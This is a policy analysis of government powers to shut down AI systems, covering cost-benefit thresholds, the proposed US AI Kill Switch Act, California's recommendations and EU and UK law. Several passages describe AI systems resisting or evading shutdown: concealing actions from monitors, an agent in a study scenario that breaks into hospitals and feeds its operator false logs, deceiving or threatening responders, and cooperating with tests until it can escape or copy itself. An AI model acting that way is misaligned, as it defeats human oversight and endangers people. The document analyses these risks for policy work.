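The inequality overstates the pulse's harm, because some of its victims would have died anyway if the AI had killed everyone. Correcting for this hardly changes the result when the threat is 10%. But if extinction were otherwise certain, everyone the pulse killed would have died soon anyway, so any real chance of success would justify using it. Someone who is nearly certain of extinction can therefore accept a measure that someone who puts the risk at 10% should reject.

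But even certain extinction wouldn't justify a measure that helps the AI. A pulse that missed protected machines but destroyed the grid could leave people less able to respond. In that case e, the share of the danger that the measure removes, would be negative, and a larger threat would strengthen the case against using the pulse. A global internet shutdown has a similar weakness if the AI can find other ways to communicate and the people trying to remove it can't.

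### Whether preparation makes a shutdown easier to justify

Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know society can survive it. He prioritizes food and medicine supplies, along with spare capacity in the power system.

Preparation can greatly reduce the evidence needed to justify a measure. In an earlier example, cutting the power to a site prevented 900 expected deaths if an AI system had escaped, and killed 50 patients whether or not it had. The cut saves lives on average only if the chance that the system has escaped is above about 5.6%. If tested generators and paper records reduced the patient deaths to five, the threshold would fall to about 0.56%.

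The same change could lead to many more shutdowns. Suppose there are 20 alerts a year and each has a 2% chance of being real. Officials shouldn't cut the power for any of them without preparation, but with it, the inequality supports cutting the power every time. The cuts would prevent an expected 360 deaths a year but kill 100 people, and on average more than 19 of the alerts would be false alarms. Anyone who thinks killing one bystander is as bad as failing to save five people would still reject this policy.

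If shutdowns were less disruptive, governments could also be tempted to use them for other purposes. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Governments have imposed them during protests and elections, and some have done so to stop cheating in school exams. An official who could suspend AI services might claim an emergency to silence critics or favour one company. Hackers, or the AI system itself, might also take control of the shutdown mechanism.

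Developers may become less careful too, as governments might if they expected reflective particles to protect them from climate change. A company that trusts its kill switch may release a model it would otherwise have kept back. Gruetzemacher hopes that a credible threat of shutdown could also reduce risk by deterring an AI system from trying to take control. That would depend on how the system assessed its chances, and he recognises that a system expecting to be replaced soon may take large risks.

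Some preparations for a shutdown carry a greater risk of misuse than others. A hospital that tests its generators and keeps a local copy of its records protects its patients if officials cut the power, whether for good reasons or bad ones, and also protects them from fires and faulty updates. A central switch that can suspend every AI service speeds up a shutdown, justified or not, but doesn't protect the patients. Governments therefore have good reason to pay for backups even if they can't agree on who may order a shutdown.

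A fallback model reduces the harm of losing a model only if the same order or fault doesn't remove both. A company that used Mythos as its backup for Fable would have lost both on 12 June. Guccione advises companies to list the models they use and the processes that depend on them, and Barlet recommends having alternatives from more than one supplier. But if customers can easily move to another model, attackers may be able to as well, which would reduce the benefit of suspending the first one.

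Drills can reveal dependencies that nobody has listed. The RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe helped identify missing plans, but it couldn't show whether a particular generator would start. A hospital could learn more by working without its AI services for an hour on a quiet day, with staff ready to end the test if a patient was in danger. Its managers might discover that the pharmacy system depends on a service they had forgotten, and fix the problem before an emergency.

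Many organisations may be unprepared even to stop their own AI agents. ITPro reports that Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, and the survey may not represent organisations in general.

Gruetzemacher considers resilience more politically achievable than slowing AI development, but he also writes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Backups cost money every year, and their benefits may never be seen. They would be easier to defend as protection against ordinary outages, which are certain to happen again, than as preparation for an AI emergency that may never happen.

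## Legal powers to order an AI shutdown

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force an AI company to suspend its models, but those controls were not designed for emergency shutdowns. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI by July, which left AI subject to state laws and general statutes. Lawmakers have since proposed powers designed for emergency shutdowns. Each proposal has to specify whom officials may give orders to, what evidence they need and how much harm an order may do.

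### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu Agency reports that the department would not get direct access to the companies' servers, so each company would carry out the order itself.

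#### Which companies and systems it covers

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company could release an extremely capable model in January and not be covered by the bill until the following year, because it earned nothing from the model the year before. The secretary could close this gap when updating both definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors to consider include the model's capabilities, how the developer provides access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine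 its behaviour) and the cost of compliance for small businesses.

#### What triggers an order

The secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- **Sabotage:** interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- **Harm:** a system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
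- **Concealment:** a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control:** a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the second trigger requires that someone has been harmed. This is reasonable, because a system that resists shutdown today may be much harder to stop after it has killed ten people. But the other triggers are very broad. Unlike the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, the bill's definition doesn't require that control be hard to regain. The bill gives examples, such as a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains access to its own weights, but doesn't limit the definition to them. A shopping agent that pursued a discount nobody had asked for might meet it, even if its operator could switch it off at once.

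Concealment is also hard to establish, because a monitor may have missed something the system made no attempt to hide. The bill doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. If real concealment is rare, even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms.

In another respect, the triggers are too narrow. An incident must already have occurred, so a credible warning isn't enough. If officials learned that criminals planned to use a model for an attack the next day, they might have to wait for the attack. The jailbreak that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 might not have met any of the four definitions, because a person getting around a model's safeguards is different from a model changing them.

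The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, which protects useful research because testers try to provoke concealment and sabotage. Anadolu Agency notes that the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation and so might not have activated the bill's emergency powers, even though it prompted the bill. The bill's text leaves this unclear, and a lawyer could answer that it defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which an agent attacking another company has left.

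#### Whether officials must consider the side effects

Most of the clauses don't require officials to estimate what a shutdown would do to people who depend on the system.

| Clause | What it provides | Side effects that someone must consider |
|---|---|---|
| **Definitions** | The secretary updates which companies and systems the bill covers | The cost of compliance for small businesses, but not the harm from a shutdown |
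| **Shutdown capability** | The secretary writes rules on the technical means companies must keep | The risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure |
| **Emergency order** | The secretary orders action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy | None named |
| **Notice** | The company tells users how the order might affect them | The effects on users, but only after the order |
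| **Report to Congress** | The secretary describes the incident, the order and the company | None named |
| **Review** | The company may challenge the order | None named |
| **Penalties** | The secretary may fine a company that disobeys | None named |

The rules on shutdown capability come closest. When writing them, the secretary must consider, but doesn't have to adopt, a graduated scheme in which companies could slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it or shut it down completely. The scheme could also include moving users to a backup or an earlier version. But the secretary can't predict, when writing general rules, which hospitals will depend on a particular model on the day of an emergency.

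The order has to be proportionate to the incident. Unlike the usual proportionality test, this one leaves out the harm that the order does. Suppose a model causes $100 million of damage before its developer stops it. Engineers need ten days to repair the model, and there is a 5% chance that it would do the same damage again in that time. Suspending it would cost its customers $20 million a day, or $200 million in total, to prevent an expected $5 million of damage. Officials could still call the suspension proportionate to an incident that had done $100 million of damage.

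American courts might require an agency to make the missing comparison. In a 1983 case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it entirely fails to consider an important aspect of a problem. A company could argue that hospital deaths caused by a shutdown are such an aspect. But a court would usually hear that argument after the shutdown had begun, when some of the harm might already be permanent.

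The bill also has no counterpart to the necessity test. An order to suspend a whole model could be proportionate to a serious incident even if blocking one customer would have been enough.

#### How a company could challenge an order

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. American appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and nothing in the bill prevents this.

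Only the company has these rights under the bill. A hospital that loses its records system would have to rely on the company to argue the hospital's case, and the company might not want to antagonise the department.

The bill sets no expiry date for orders and does not require them to be lifted when the danger ends. The Fable suspension lasted 18 days. Under the bill's timetable, the department would have had to answer a petition within about the first week, but it could have refused the petition and kept the order in place indefinitely. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. This would protect trade secrets and security details but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether an order was justified.

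#### Penalties and the 30-day grace period

After giving a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the secretary could fine it up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general requirements and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency clause. The larger fine would be severe for the smallest companies covered. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might find the fine cheaper than a shutdown. The secretary could also refer the matter to the attorney general, who could ask a court to order the company to comply.

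Another clause in the bill weakens the duty to keep a working switch. Noncompliance caused by a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a minor fault found in a routine check, but a company whose switch failed during an emergency could use the same clause to avoid a fine.

The reporting timetable has a similar weakness. A company would have up to 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the department, so officials might not hear of it in time to order a shutdown within an hour.

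#### The bill's prospects

The House bill, H.R. 9917, was in committee in late August, according to *AI Kill Switch Act*, an entry on the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office in August, Congressman Ted Lieu said he wanted it passed before the end of the year because AI agents were already breaking into other companies. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

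The November elections may have improved the bill's chances. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported the bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract majorities that large, but he advocates AI regulation and says the evidence is less clear than for some other measures.

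### Leaving the switch with the company

The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill by the Republican senator John Kennedy, would require developers who sell advanced AI models in the United States to build in a kill switch. Kennedy said the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

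On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to fast-track the bill, a procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. The Senate hasn't voted the bill down, but it can't fast-track it unless Paul changes his mind. Paul warned that an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into systems that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay.

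Kennedy's approach prevents a minister or agency from shutting down a company for political reasons. Its weakness is that a developer may wait too long, because it loses revenue by shutting down its model, while other people may suffer most of the harm if the model stays on. A developer may also act too hastily if it fears a lawsuit over the AI system's conduct more than complaints from customers who lose access. In either case, it has no particular reason to count the harm to hospitals fully unless it is legally liable for that harm.

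### California's order and recommendations

California considered a kill switch before Congress did. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. He returned to the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026. The order gave state agencies and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but did not require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) adds that they were to assess whether requiring kill switches, continually checked by independent verifiers, was technically feasible and would work.

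California Governor Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They include emergency shutdown authority for the state, and his announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also lists a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would use its shutdown power when companies refused to contain their systems. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in an Arabic article on California's move to take the AI off-switch from companies, reports that the power would also cover companies unable to act.

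UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the conditions, which differ from those of the federal bill in several ways:

- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. They wouldn't have to wait for an incident.
- They would have to use the least restrictive measure sufficient to eliminate the threat.
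- They would have to withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed.
- The state's emergency office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

An order would take effect before a court had reviewed it, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction.

These conditions come closer to the tests of necessity and proportionality than anything in the federal bill does. But "sufficient to eliminate the threat" has the same flaw as Birch's adequacy test. Suppose that disabling one capability would remove 95% of the danger and harm almost nobody, while a full shutdown would remove all of it but kill 50 hospital patients. Read literally, the rule requires the shutdown, because only that eliminates the threat. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring officials to compare the options in pairs, as Lazar recommends.

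California would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that companies might not have to report some incidents under the existing law, SB 53, because it covers only those that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill's harm trigger is much lower, at 10 deaths or $100 million.

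The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to make "real shutdown authority" law. Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation but took no position on the shutdown power in the statement that CalMatters quotes.

A state's shutdown order would also affect people far outside the state. If California ordered a company in San Francisco to suspend its main model, the company's customers in Ohio and Germany would lose access to it too. A state official might give their losses less weight than a national or international body would.

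### Powers in the European Union and Britain

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Under Article 93 it may, where necessary and appropriate, ask a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

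The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making any request. The Act therefore allows action before anyone suffers harm, but its procedures suit a danger that develops over weeks and are not designed for an alert that officials must handle within an hour.

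The Act doesn't require the Commission to estimate how many patients a recall would endanger. However, proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so a provider could challenge a recall in the EU's courts if the Commission had ignored such effects. As in the American proposals, the challenge wouldn't suspend the recall unless a judge ordered it.

A recall would also apply only to the European market. It could protect European customers from a model with weak safeguards, but it wouldn't stop an escaped system running on servers in Texas.

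The British government has refused to create a dedicated kill switch. Ministers might still be able to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. The regulations must be necessary, urgent and proportionate to the emergency. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this general law allows action before an emergency occurs and sets an expiry date. But it doesn't make companies build a switch beforehand, so ministers might have the legal power to order a shutdown that nobody could carry out.

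### Why a lawful order might not stop the system

Colgan and his co-authors published at Brown University, on 28 October 2026, their study of American shutdown powers. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. They set out six steps, from the most precise to the least. The last column compares each step with the text of the AI Kill Switch Act.

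| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail | Does the bill help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Detect the problem** | Developer or the company using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely | Only through incident reports |
| **2. Disconnect it and cancel its passwords** | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about | Partly, by requiring means to block accounts |
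| **3. Shut down the model** | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines | Yes, where the developer is in control |
| **4. Shut down the building** | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | No, unless the operator is also a covered company |
| **5. Force a network disconnection** | Network companies | Officials must reach many firms, and one missed route may be enough | No |
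| **6. Cut the grid power** | Electricity company or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system moves abroad | No |

The study describes a case in which steps 2 and 3 fail. A medium-sized company licenses a powerful model and adapts it for cyber operations. It runs the agent on rented machines in a shared data centre, where the original developer has no control over it. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new accounts in the company's name and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

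The AI Kill Switch Act might not help in this case. The developer may be large enough to receive an order, but it can't stop the agent. The company running the agent could stop it, but probably doesn't earn the $500 million a year from it needed to qualify for an order. The bill doesn't mention data centres, network companies or electricity suppliers, so an order to them would need another legal basis.

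If a private firm refuses to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and they describe cutting grid power as a weak fallback at best. A judge could order a data-centre operator to shut down, but that takes time. Officials would also have to find the right building, which may be harder than finding the site where a developer trained the model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Many more sites could therefore run it, and they are smaller and less conspicuous.

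An agent that wanted to avoid a shutdown could also make several steps fail at once. It could deceive or threaten the people responsible, or interfere with the computers they would use to carry out the order. The chance that every step fails may therefore be much higher than officials would estimate if they treated the failures as independent.

Colgan and colleagues consider only systems that can't quickly move elsewhere, and they concede that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that copies itself faster than officials can act. They also leave aside a civilisation-wide emergency, in which officials might disregard legal obstacles. The officials in the opening example may face such an emergency. They might cut the power unlawfully and defend their decision afterwards, but they would still have to stop the backup generators.

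### Objections to government shutdown powers

#### Vague triggers

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier argue in Lawfare that the proposals are dangerously unclear. The AI Kill Switch Act names the official who decides on a shutdown, but it is much less clear about when one is justified, since an official could apply its definition of loss of control to trivial misbehaviour.

The office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the power as covering AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Congress could write that limit into the triggers. An order might require strong evidence that a system is likely to cause deaths or major damage soon, whether or not an incident has happened. This would exclude the shopping agent and include the planned attack. It would also answer part of Paul's objection, although medical software built on a dangerous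 model would still stop working when the model was shut down.

Even with better definitions, officials will be uncertain about the facts. They will have ambiguous logs and little time, and some will order a shutdown for a danger that doesn't exist.

#### Political abuse

An administration could use a shutdown order to punish a company that criticised it or to help a competitor. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and expects governments to take more control of advanced AI. But he fears leaving that control to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and wants security measures that distribute some of the power.

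One clause of the AI Kill Switch Act is particularly open to abuse. After a covered incident, the secretary could order a company to suspend a user whom the secretary had identified as at risk of breaking the law or merely the company's terms of service. An official could try to use this against a journalist or a political opponent, although the order would still have to be proportionate to the incident. Congress could delete the reference to terms of service without making the power less useful in an emergency.

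It could also require that a second, independent official approve an order, that the reasons be published within days, and that the order expire unless a court renews it. Public fear makes these safeguards more important, because an official who orders an unnecessary shutdown may be popular for it. In a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

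A power to shut down an AI within an hour must let someone act before a judge has examined the evidence. Safeguards can shorten an abusive shutdown and hold the official who ordered it accountable, but they can't guarantee that none will occur.

#### A switch that attackers could use

Hackers who gained control of a shutdown mechanism could cut off many hospitals and businesses at once. The AI Kill Switch Act reduces this risk by leaving the switches with separate companies instead of creating a central government switch. Because developers can already turn off their own services, the bill may add less danger than the phrase "kill switch" suggests.

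Attackers might still forge an order. The bill includes no procedure for checking that an order is genuine, and a company facing a fine of $20 million a day may not want to spend long checking. Congress could require a secure channel and confirmation by two named officials. But if authorised people can trigger a shutdown quickly, no procedure can fully prevent a corrupt insider or someone with stolen credentials from doing the same.

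#### False confidence

Relying on a kill switch is dangerous if the switch doesn't work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them, and that powerful systems run across many computers. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain a switch, but it requires an inspection only after a company confirms that it has carried out an order.

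California's experts recommend regular independent tests of whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These tests would reveal many ordinary failures, but they would be less informative about a system that recognised a test and cooperated until it had a real chance to escape. Al Bayan reports that the recommendations also acknowledge how difficult it would be to disable models already running on independent servers. Changing the legal wording of a shutdown order would not remove this difficulty.

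#### Slower innovation

The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should let people experiment with new technologies unless there is a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Even if officials never use a shutdown power, customers may hesitate to build essential services on a model that the government could suspend overnight.

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act answer that cars can go fast because they have brakes. Moran says that development should continue but people must keep the ability to control what they build. The comparison works well for the duty to build a shutdown mechanism, which a company would want anyway if its agents started attacking other firms. It works less well for the government's power to order a shutdown, because a driver decides when to brake, whereas the company would not control when an order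 came. Narrow triggers, expiry dates and compensation for wrongful orders would make it easier for companies and their customers to plan for such orders, though compensation might also make officials hesitate in a real emergency.
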